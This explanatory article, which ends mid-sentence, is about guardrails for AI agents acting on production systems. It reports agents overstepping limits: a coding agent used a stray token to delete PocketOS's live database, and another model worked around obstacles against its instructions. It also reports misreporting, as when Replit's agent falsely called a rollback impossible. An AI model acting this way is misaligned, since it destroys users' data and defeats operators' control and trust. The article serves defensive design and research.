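# Guardrails and human-centred workflow design for AI agents acting on live production systems

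## What agents do on live systems, and how a repair becomes an outage

A production system is a running service that real users depend on, such as a booking site and the database behind it. Engineers usually keep other copies for development and testing, including staging, the copy that most resembles the live one. An incident is an unplanned disruption of the live service that needs a response. The operator is the person responsible for the service during an incident, usually an engineer on call. Companies have begun to give parts of the operator's work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result. Some agents only diagnose faults. Others also change the live service to repair them, and a wrong change can do more harm than the original fault. Guardrails are controls on these agents meant to prevent or limit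 that harm.

Responding to an incident takes five steps. A person or, more often, an automatic alarm detects a problem, such as one checkout in five failing. The operator investigates by reading logs, graphs and the list of recent changes. She then chooses a mitigation, which is any action that stops or reduces the harm, whether or not it removes the cause. If a new version of the payment service went out ten minutes before the failures began, going back to the old version is a good mitigation even though nobody yet knows what is wrong with the new one. She executes the mitigation, then verifies whether the checkouts have recovered. Often they have not, and she goes back to investigating.

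An agent can take over any of these steps. During detection and investigation it mostly reads data, so its mistakes waste time and may mislead the operator. When it executes a mitigation, its mistakes change the service itself. Agents also reach live systems when there is no incident. Developers use coding agents to write software and run commands on their own machines, which may hold production credentials. Every accident described below that an agent caused involved a coding agent.

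A model produces only text, so it needs other programs to do the work. A tool call is a structured request to one of these programs, such as a "restart" command with the name of a service. The software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways of managing rented cloud servers: code libraries, typed commands, configuration files and web consoles. All four use the provider's API, the set of requests that its servers accept from other programs, and every change ends as one or more of those requests. Engineers can therefore control an agent by putting an enforcement point in front of the API, a component that every tool call must pass before it takes effect. But an agent with a working credential and an open route to the API can skip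 the tools its developers chose and write the request itself.

### Instructions and guardrails

An instruction, such as "never delete production data", is part of the model's prompt and makes some outputs less likely. A guardrail is a control outside the model that blocks, changes, limits or delays an agent's action, or passes the decision to a person. It acts on the request after the model has produced it. If the agent's credential doesn't permit deletion, the deletion fails however the model interpreted its prompt. Guardrails also fail when someone misconfigures them or when the agent reaches the infrastructure by a route that has none, but an engineer can check for these faults.

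Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, tasks on a simulated desktop where the proper solution had been made impossible. The model frequently worked around the obstacle without asking. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which documents its test results, that Opus 4.6 did this even under prompts that discouraged it, which earlier models had not done. When instructed to use only the graphical interface, the model often got past broken pages by running JavaScript or calling an exposed API.

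But the same document also reports that Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about risky infrastructure actions, such as deleting data volumes, in more than a hundred coding scenarios graded by another Claude model. Extra prompting to follow instructions and check with the user when unsure made it noticeably safer still, so such instructions are worth writing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's third-party summary of Anthropic's later results, gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions in production. Rates on constructed scenarios do not measure how often an agent will do damage in ordinary use, and they have not reached zero. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a newer model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

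### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software keeps reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental businesses. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway gave its account on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

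The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor, and ran Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not what the system expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. For that it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the production volume. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

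Railway's servers handled the request like any other with a valid token and deleted the volume at once. Deleting it through Railway's web dashboard would have started a 48-hour waiting period, during which the customer could have cancelled. Railway's staff already knew of this difference. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command and asked for help on the company's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the API skipped the waiting period and that the deletion was permanent. The customer mentioned no agent, so the lack of a waiting period was dangerous to people as well.

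Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

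The deleted data could be restored. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but he did not say which of these the company used. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

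Press accounts of the incident vary. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". No such command appears in Crane's account or in Railway's, and the only trigger on record is the credential mismatch. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, wrote that the developer had given the agent access to production. Critics on social media said much the same, and ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." Railway's account supports him on that. The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower powers, but they agree on how broad this token's powers were. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back, Crane announced the recovery himself, and Tom's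 Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as recovered "apparently in full". Full recovery is better supported, though the evidence for it comes from the companies involved.

Neither company explains why the agent picked that volume. When Crane asked the agent, its reply was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, followed by a list of the rules it had broken. This reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane and much of the press called it a confession. The model generated it as it generates any other text, by continuing a conversation, which by then included the database deletion and a demand for an explanation. A contrite answer is a likely continuation whether or not it describes what actually caused the deletion.

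Agents also get simpler facts about their own actions wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from Replit, a coding platform, wiped live data during a declared freeze on all changes. The agent then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback (a return to an earlier state) was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, according to the software writer Jack Vanlightly.

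Crane wrote that the rules quoted in the PocketOS reply are consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and with his own project rules, so the model probably did have those instructions. The longest one quoted forbids destructive commands to *git*, the program that tracks versions of source code. A sensible engineer would have inferred that other destructive commands were also forbidden, but the instruction as worded did not cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a git command.

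### The controls that were missing

Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the enforcement belongs in the API, the tokens and the code that carries out deletions. Going back through the case, one can find a place for a control at almost every step:

1. While working on staging, the agent could read a credential that was valid in production. With a credential scoped to staging, and no other within reach, it could not have touched the live volume.
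2. No rule applied to the request. An enforcement point could have refused every volume deletion that came from an agent.
3. Nobody, and no program, worked out what the deletion would do. A lookup of the volume's identifier should have shown that a live database was using it.
4. The deletion did not need a person's consent. Crane wants confirmations for destructive operations that an agent cannot complete by itself.
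5. Even with an approval step, the approver would have needed a screen that named the production database, since a bare volume identifier looks the same for staging and for production.
6. The API deleted at once and took the backups out of the customer's reach in the same stroke. Delayed deletion and separately held backups would have made this a nuisance. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.
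7. Afterwards Crane had no working route to a recovery. He was running an incident without knowing whether his provider held a copy of the data.
8. Testing had not caught the problem. Cooper's first response, as Crane reports it, was that this should not be possible and "We have evals for this", evals being automated tests of an agent's behaviour. Whatever they covered, an old API route still deleted immediately.

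Cursor advertises guardrails of its own that can stop destructive commands, but Crane does not say how he had set them. A check inside Cursor may have been absent, switched off or broken.

A legal commentary on Mondaq gives a shorter list of the same kind and rightly notes that the principles behind it are decades older than AI agents. But it wrongly calls the deletion request "unauthenticated". The request carried a valid token, so Railway's servers had no reason to refuse it, and checking identity alone would not have helped.

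### Why live systems are harder than test systems

If the agent had deleted a staging volume, PocketOS might have lost an afternoon. Because the system was live, the harm reached the rental counters of other companies. Engineers call the extent of the possible harm, in parts of the system and in users, an action's blast radius. It is often hard to judge from the command alone. Yang and colleagues point out that cloud resources depend on one another, so changing one may force changes to others, and that some apparent edits make the provider destroy a resource and build a new one. Switching a virtual machine from the standard type to the "spot" type does this, and their prototype agents failed more often on it than on changes in place. Those prototypes ran on GPT-4-era models and attempted only three update tasks, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents, but cloud resources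 still depend on one another.

In a case from July 2026, a stronger model missed a command's hidden effect. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) relays a Reddit user's account of Claude Opus 5 working on a hobby website. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command takes the address of a "shadow" database, which the tool empties and rebuilds for the comparison, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. This affected all 22 tables. A rule that looked only for the word "delete" would not have stopped the command.

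Whether an action can be undone may depend on how it was carried out, even when the loss looks much the same to the owner. A later Railway customer wiped a production database by running a command inside it, then asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply in the thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two cases were very different because, in the PocketOS incident, Railway had a snapshot that protected against deletion of a whole volume.

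The agent also sees only part of the system. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live network, services and database. Fortune (2026) traced this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation with wrong information about which resources were real and which were duplicates safe to remove. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev recover his data. One of the prototypes built by Yang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Its record of the infrastructure's state was too long for the model to read at once, and the prototype completed only a third of its update tasks.

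These are all reasons for an agent to stop and ask. Stopping does almost no harm on a test system, and it would have done almost none at PocketOS, where nothing in production was broken when the agent acted. During an incident, the service is already failing, and users keep losing access while the agent waits. A guardrail on restarts can protect users by blocking a bad one, but it can also prolong the outage by blocking one that is needed. Whoever sets the rule has to estimate the harm of waiting as well as the harm of acting, and those estimates will be very different for a corrupted payments database and a slow search page.

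## Identity and permissions

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, even when it misdiagnoses a fault or misreads its prompt, or when an approver approves an action too quickly. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs.

An agent can often do more than its assigned permissions suggest. It can use any credential it finds, such as the stray token at PocketOS, and it can use some permissions to gain others. For example, an agent that can edit access roles can give itself any right it lacks.

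### One request from start to finish

Before an agent can restart a failing checkout service, the program that runs the agent has to prove its identity. If it used a stored password, anyone who copied the password could pose as the agent. Microsoft documents a method that needs no stored password on servers connected to Azure, its cloud. The program requests a credential and receives the path of a file on the same machine that only administrators and one designated group may read. It then reads the file and repeats the request with the contents attached, which proves that it is running on that machine under an authorised account.

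The identity service then issues a token that records who it belongs to, what it permits and when it expires. In the strictest version, the token permits one task on one resource, in this case restarting checkout in one region within the next ten minutes. The program sends the restart request with the token. The cloud's API checks the token, restarts the service and logs the agent's identity. After ten minutes the token stops working, so a copy left in a script or log is useless to anyone who finds it.

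A short lifetime does little to prevent misuse while the token is valid, since ten minutes is enough to delete a database. The token's narrow scope has to prevent that. Short-lived tokens also make the repair depend on the identity service. If the outage has taken down that service too, the agent cannot get a token and someone has to make the repair another way.

### Borrowed access or a separate identity

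The agent in this example had its own identity. An agent can instead use the access of the person it works for, which is easier for a coding agent on a developer's laptop because the credentials are already there.

In *What it takes to let an agent take action in production*, Yin makes a good argument for giving an agent no more access than its user has. Yin writes on behalf of Resolve AI, which sells such agents and applies this limit to them. Its users also cannot approve actions they aren't allowed to perform themselves. Without the limit, a junior engineer who isn't allowed to restart the payments database could ask the agent to do it. Yin writes that in such cases "there is no clean answer about what should have happened."

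Google forbids its agents to run on their developers' credentials. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains why (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). Some engineers have standing (always-on) access to systems that serve the whole world, and an agent with the same access could take those systems down after a single bad prompt. An agent also acts faster than a person, so a failure can spread further before anyone steps in. Google therefore gives each agent a separate identity and grants it permissions only on demand.

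Google reserves some actions for people, and its systems can enforce this only if they can distinguish agents from people. Google also wants reliable records, because investigators need to know after an accident which agent did what. If an agent used an engineer's credentials, the log might show only the engineer.

An agent also can't borrow a user's access when nobody is signed in, as when an alert fires at three in the morning. Microsoft recommends borrowed access for an agent that works for a signed-in user, and separate access for one that runs in the background overnight.

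The two sides worry about different failures, and a company can guard against both by requiring every action to fall within the agent's own rights and, when the agent is working for someone, within that person's rights. Resolve AI already has part of this. Its agent has a separate identity, and Yin writes that the log records both the agent that proposed an action and the person who approved it.

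Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs services on Azure, combines the designs differently. According to Microsoft, Azure creates an identity for each agent when a customer sets it up. Before acting, the agent checks whether that identity has the necessary role. If it doesn't, the agent can temporarily use an administrator's permissions with that administrator's consent, which ordinary users cannot give. The agent can then exceed its own permissions, which makes it important that the administrator understands the request before agreeing.

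### The AWS outage of December 2025

An AI agent's use of its operator's permissions was part of an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, though Amazon disputes the press account. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Standard, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes to a live system in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that four people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper this account and that the interruption affected parts of mainland China. In the Financial Times article itself, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did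 not need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

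The accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, but called this a coincidence and denies that the tool was the cause. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never made its internal report public, so outsiders cannot check why the agent deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped both Kiro and a careless engineer. But an engineer may hold a broad role for years without thinking of deleting a live environment to fix a fault in it. A company that gives an agent the same role relies on the agent to avoid such actions too.

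The evidence for a second outage is weaker. Jacobs relays a claim by three employees that Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. In March 2026 Amazon gave a similar explanation for separate incidents on its shopping site. According to Fortune, the company said publicly that only one of them involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting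 to discuss it.

### Read-only access and separate environments

The simplest narrow role lets an agent look at a system but not change it. In Azure SRE Agent, this is the Reader level. Microsoft says any repair at this level requires the user's permissions and explicit approval. The other level, Privileged, lets the agent restart containers or add capacity by itself. Microsoft advises customers to choose it only once they trust the agent's behaviour.

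A separate setting decides whether the agent waits for approval before it acts. Requiring approval is not a substitute for limiting permissions, because a Privileged agent still has the power to act while it waits, and a bug in the approval step could let a bad action through. If the agent had only a Reader's permissions, the API would reject the same request.

Read-only agents can still shorten an incident. Google's AI Alert system has read-only access and spends about two minutes collecting evidence before an alert reaches the engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that a related tool, which suggests a probable cause and leaves the repair to the engineer, cut the mean time to mitigate by 10% in a controlled comparison. Google measured its own tool, however, and the paper does not specify when the timing started.

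The main drawback of read-only access is that the agent may find a fault it cannot repair while the only person who can is asleep. This drawback is probably smaller in an incident nobody foresaw, because the agent can read logs whether or not anyone predicted the fault, and most engineers would want to carry out an unfamiliar repair themselves. But read-only access offers little protection if the agent can read files or logs that contain working production tokens.

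Separating staging from production guards against actions that are harmless in staging but would do serious damage in production. Each environment has its own accounts and credentials, and production rejects credentials from staging. If an agent working in staging mistakes the live database for a test copy, it gets an error. However, an agent confined to staging can't see faults that appear only under real traffic and with real data. Read-only access to production lets it see many of these, but some appear only when an engineer changes something in the live system and watches what happens.

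### Typed actions in place of a command line

An agent with access to the right resources may still have far more ways of changing them than it needs. A command line accepts anything the shell can run, including combinations nobody thought of. A typed action is a named operation with fixed fields. "Restart service" might have fields for the service and the region, and the software rejects a request if either value is missing or outside the permitted set. An agent limited to a list of such actions can't delete an environment unless deletion is on the list. The idea is older than AI agents. In its 2020 book on secure and reliable systems, Google advised engineers to avoid open-ended interactive interfaces and build small APIs that each do one thing, so that they could apply least privilege to each.

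Google's production agents choose from a registry of approved mitigations, such as moving traffic away from a site or adding capacity. A separate service turns the choice into an exact plan and carries it out, so the agent needs no shell or credential that would let it bypass the registry. The agent can still choose badly. A request to restart the wrong service may be correctly formed, and catching it requires further rules, often written in a policy language, or a prediction of the effects.

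*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the interface matters when an agent configures a computer network. The study used an emulated network of about 25 nodes, with around ten kinds of existing service and thousands of configuration items that a careless change could break. The model, prompt and step limit stayed the same, and only the interface for making changes varied. One group of agents had a raw shell. A second had a restricted command line that accepted only configuration commands and kept a snapshot for recovery, and a third had the same command line with a blocklist of destructive commands. The last group used typed requests. Software applied each request as a transaction, checking the result and undoing the changes if the check failed.

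The agents either set up a new service or changed the network of an existing customer with 25 sites, adding two sites, moving two and removing one. The numbers of successful runs were:

| Interface | New service | New service, with network faults | Changes for an existing customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Restricted command line | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 | not reported |
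| Restricted command line with blocklist | 11 of 20 | 1 of 4 | not reported |
| Typed requests | not reported | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

On the existing customer's network, typed requests succeeded in all six scenarios and the raw shell failed in all six. If the interfaces were equally good and each scenario had exactly one winner, all six would go the same way once in 32 times (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.031), so chance is unlikely to explain this result, even with so few runs. The typed runs took 3 steps and about 42,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The shell runs took 40 steps and about 375,000 tokens, but 40 was the limit, so these figures show only what the failed runs used. The differences between the command-line versions could easily be due to chance.

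It isn't clear that the typed fields themselves made the difference. Typed requests came with a transaction layer that engineers had already built and tested. In the runs with faults, the shell agents also had to read a broken network to choose each command, and the typed interface did not depend on this. Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot cannot separate these effects.

They had also predicted that typed requests would do less damage to other customers' services, but no run damaged them, whichever interface the agent used. They credit tenant isolation, which keeps each customer in a separate routing table so that one customer's traffic can't leak into another's even if their addresses overlap. They add that agents in difficulty abandoned the task and left other customers' services alone. Since every run had isolation, the experiment can't separate its effect from that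 of the agents giving up. There were only ten typed runs, and a true accident rate of one in four would produce ten clean runs about 6% of the time. Bracciale and colleagues set a standard of about one in 100,000 for real networks.

Isolation is still a sensible safeguard because it confines errors whichever interface the agent uses. However, it does not protect the customer whose network the agent is changing. With the raw shell, the agent set up about 85% of that customer's required connections every time and never finished. Isolation also does not protect resources that customers share. If several customers depend on one list of firewall rules, a command that empties the list affects them all.

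### Repairs that are not on the list

A typed list contains only the repairs that somebody thought of in advance. Bracciale and colleagues expect an interface closer to the device to do better on some tasks, such as tuning dynamic routing, but they did not test this in their pilot. In Yang and colleagues' GPT-4-era prototypes, a command-line agent and an agent that wrote structured configuration files both succeeded in every trial at setting up virtual machines. The command-line agent also succeeded in 80% of monitoring trials, but the other agent managed only 40%, partly because configuration files describe what should exist and contain little about how it is running. These results are weak evidence because they cover so few tasks, but they suggest giving an agent broad access for inspecting a system and narrow access for changing it.

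Google's book includes "breakglass", an override for emergencies that normal permissions do not cover, among the practices of least privilege. It gives someone wide access for a short time and leaves a record for later review. The operator should control this override. If an agent can lift its own limits whenever it judges that there is an emergency, the limits depend on the same model they are meant to contain. The operator can instead read the agent's findings and type the unusual command herself, though this is slower than letting the agent run it.

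In Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, a product catalogue begins returning errors after an operator clearing out old permissions deletes the one that let the catalogue reach its database. Nobody has changed the catalogue's code or settings. Least privilege makes this kind of outage more likely, because a program with no spare permissions breaks when it loses one. Restoring the permission is quick, but it requires the authority to grant permissions, and an agent with that authority could widen its own access. A typed action that restores only recently deleted permissions would be much safer, but an engineer would need to write it before the outage.

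## Writing rules and enforcing them at the tool call

Typed actions limit what an agent can request, and permissions limit which services it can touch, but neither determines whether now is a good time to restart a service. A restart during an incident may end it, while the same restart in the middle of a deployment could leave some servers on the old version and some on the new. Engineers can write such conditions into a policy, a set of rules that a program can evaluate. In a practice called policy as code, they keep the policy with their other source code, where colleagues review and test every change.

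### The path of a tool call

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe an enforcement point in detail in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work for the software company Redpanda, which runs a fuller version in production. Suppose an agent asks to restart the checkout service. The enforcement point intercepts the call and attaches the agent's identity. It gets this identity from the platform, because an agent that could state its own could claim to be one with looser rules. A component called a connector then translates the request into the terms the rules use: who is acting, the action, the resource it affects and its arguments.

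Next, the enforcement point adds trusted facts about the live system, such as whether an incident is open. It evaluates the rules against all of this and permits, denies or defers the call. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent and is denied if none arrives in time.

The enforcement point can change a call that it permits by narrowing a query, capping the number of records or altering an argument. For example, it might reduce a request to restart all forty copies of a service to four. It sends the request with a credential that the agent never holds, filters the response before it reaches the model, and writes the decision to an audit log. The log should contain both the original and the rewritten request, or an investigator may attribute the rewritten one to the agent.

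The facts a rule checks have to come from places the agent cannot write to. If the agent can open incident tickets, it can satisfy a rule that requires an open incident by opening one. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built an enforcement point that takes its facts from a snapshot of the live records and its own log of earlier calls. It never treats text that a tool returns to the agent as evidence, so a note claiming the customer has already agreed has no effect.

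Both designs deny a call unless a rule permits it. This default would have blocked the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, even if nobody had written a rule about volumes, provided that the request had to pass the enforcement point. It also blocks good repairs that nobody listed. Millstone and colleagues compared agents with and without their controls in 3,621 trials on simulated versions of the ticketing systems Jira and ServiceNow. With the controls, the share of runs that exposed protected data or completed a forbidden change fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share that fulfilled the user's request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. They did not evaluate controls on production changes.

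The two teams disagree about what to tell the agent after a denial. Millstone and colleagues say only that the call failed, because reasons would help an attacker work out the policy. Sankar and colleagues return the rule that failed and a hint about how to satisfy it. Across five models, these explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, mostly by reducing pointless retries, and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Every retry during an incident prolongs the outage, so an explanation is probably worth the risk for an internal repair agent, as long as the agent cannot fabricate the missing fact.

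### When the enforcement point fails

The enforcement point can crash, or a system that supplies its facts can stop responding. For example, a rule may allow a restart only if no deployment is running. If the deployment system is down, a carelessly written program may treat the missing answer as "none running" and allow the restart. LeanGuard avoids this by distinguishing a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and it denies the call in the second case, which engineers call failing closed. Millstone and colleagues' design also fails closed when it cannot establish the agent's identity or load the policy.

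Failing closed puts safety ahead of availability, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) acknowledge of their own system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. None of the three teams tested failing closed on a service that was already down. In a large outage, the incident tracker or the enforcement point may also go down, and then the agent cannot make even an obviously good repair. Failing open would be worse, because the agent would have its widest powers when facts about the system are missing. It makes more sense to run the enforcement point on separate infrastructure from the services it protects. Reads can go through their own path with a read-only credential, so that the agent can keep investigating. The operator also needs a way to make changes that doesn't depend on the enforcement point, such as the breakglass access described in Google's book.

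### Two rule languages

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, usually an action the agent is about to take. The condition is a list of checks that must all be true for the rule to apply. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a fixed action in place of the planned one, or make the model re-examine its plan.

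Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud division, has two kinds of rule. A permit rule allows a type of agent or user to take an action on a resource if certain conditions hold. A forbid rule blocks an action and overrides every permit. Cedar denies any request that no permit covers.

An AgentSpec rule describes when to intervene, and a call that doesn't trigger a rule goes ahead. "Restart only if an incident is open" therefore has to be written as "stop a restart if no incident is open". If someone forgets to write a rule, AgentSpec allows the action, whereas Cedar blocks any action that lacks a permit. On a live system, a missing permit is usually easier to notice and fix than a missing rule, because somebody complains about the blocked action.

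Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their rules on code-running agents, simulated household robots and self-driving software. They gave the code agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. Their counts by category add up to 422 programs that the agent planned to run, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code it was asked for. The researchers let 58 of the flagged programs run after inspection showed they were harmless. The category closest to a production accident, deleting sensitive files, provided no evidence about the rules because the agent refused all 30 instructions.

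The robots completed no hazardous tasks under the rules, and their success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The driving software obeyed the traffic rules in every run. These results are good evidence that the language can express such rules. But Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the experiment could not measure whether an engineer would think of the right rules before an accident.

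### One policy and three calls

Suppose a company wants this policy for its repair agent. The agent may restart a stateless production service only if an incident is open for that service and no deployment is running, and at most twice in ten minutes. It may never delete a storage volume. (A stateless service keeps no data of its own, so a restart loses at most the requests in progress.) In Cedar the policy could look like this:

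```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"repair",
  action == Action::"restartService",
  resource
) when {
  resource.environment == "production" &&
  resource.stateless &&
  context.incidentOpen &&
  !context.deploymentRunning &&
  context.restartsInLastTenMinutes < 2
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"repair",
  action == Action::"deleteVolume",
  resource
);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds the facts that the enforcement point adds. The forbid rule protects against later policy changes. Cedar would already deny the deletion for lack of a permit, but if a colleague later adds a permit that lets the agent do anything to resources with a certain tag, the forbid rule will still block the deletion.

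An incident opens for the checkout service at 14:02. The agent restarts the service at 14:05 and again at 14:09, but the fault comes back each time. The agent then asks to restart it a third time, and later asks to delete a volume.

| | Restart checkout, 14:05 | Restart checkout, 14:12 | Delete the orders volume, 14:13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless production service | yes | yes | does not matter |
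| Incident open for it | yes | yes | does not matter |
| Deployment running | no | no | does not matter |
| Restarts in the last ten minutes | 0 | 2 | does not matter |
| Result | permit | deny | deny |

The enforcement point can decide the deletion from the name of the action alone. For the restarts, it has to look up the service in an inventory and then query the incident tracker and the deployment system, all of which describe the current state. The last condition also requires a record of earlier restarts, because the requests at 14:05 and 14:12 are identical, and so is everything the enforcement point can look up about checkout's current state.

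Cedar doesn't keep that record. Mondl and colleagues describe it as stateless by design, meaning it evaluates each request afresh. Another program has to count the restarts and put the number into the context, and it can easily miscount. If two restart requests arrive together after one earlier restart, both may find a count of one, and both go through. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by recording an approved call before sending it, so the next decision counts calls still in progress. A call that times out stays in the count if nobody knows whether it worked.

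A deployment can also begin between the check and the restart. To prevent that, the company needs a lock that the deployment system also uses. The author also has to decide what "twice" means, because the English wording is ambiguous and a program can't count restarts without an exact definition. The limit could apply to each service or to all services together, and it could include restarts by other agents or by the operator.

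### Rules over sequences

Counting past events is the simplest use of an agent's history, but rules can also check the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules for customer-service agents. Under one rule, the agent can open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A similar rule could let a repair agent restart a service only after it has read that service's health check and found that it failed. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks the rules while the model is still generating the tool call, and makes it generate a different one if the first would break a rule. Sankar and colleagues let a rule require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that it has held ever since some earlier event.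 The rule's author can add a time window to each condition or restrict it to events about one resource.

The order of events doesn't show where data went. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. The first uploads a harmless report to an outside website. The second copies a confidential inventory over the report. The third repeats the first exactly, but now leaks the inventory. Tether gives each file a sensitivity label that moves with the data. The copy makes the report sensitive, so Tether allows the first upload and denies the second.

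Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable copy of the file system and recording the requests it makes to the operating system. A local proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. Tether translates what it observed into a few abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks those against the policy. It then either applies the changes and releases the traffic, or discards both. This is much better than searching the command's text, which would have missed the command that emptied the hobby website's database.

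Tether cannot trace what happens inside a database, though, or in background programs that outlive the command. It can only detect contact with them and block it at the boundary. On two coding-agent benchmarks, one policy stopped every attack whose actions Tether could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Those figures are a poor guide to cloud operations, where most of the damage happens behind a provider's API. Tether can hold a request to delete a volume, but running the command in a sandbox will not reveal which customers depend on that volume.

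In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) keep the history as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point, with an arrow to every later event that it may have influenced. This helps when several agents work at once, because an ordinary log may place one agent's approval just before another agent's unrelated action. Their system, FORGE, follows the arrows back from a proposed action to everything that could have influenced it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database language suited to following chains of arrows. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the arrows lead back to both untrusted text and a secret. In one case study, FORGE requires security checks before a coding agent pushes its code.

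An extra arrow in the graph causes a needless denial, and a missing one can hide a violation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The median decision took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests. Agents lost more time working out what to do after a denial. In one small experiment, mean running time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

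### What a proof about a policy guarantees

LeanGuard takes its name from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its rules come in three kinds: permits, requirements and forbids. If *p*, *r* and *f* stand for the rules of each kind that apply to a call, then LeanGuard allows the call exactly when

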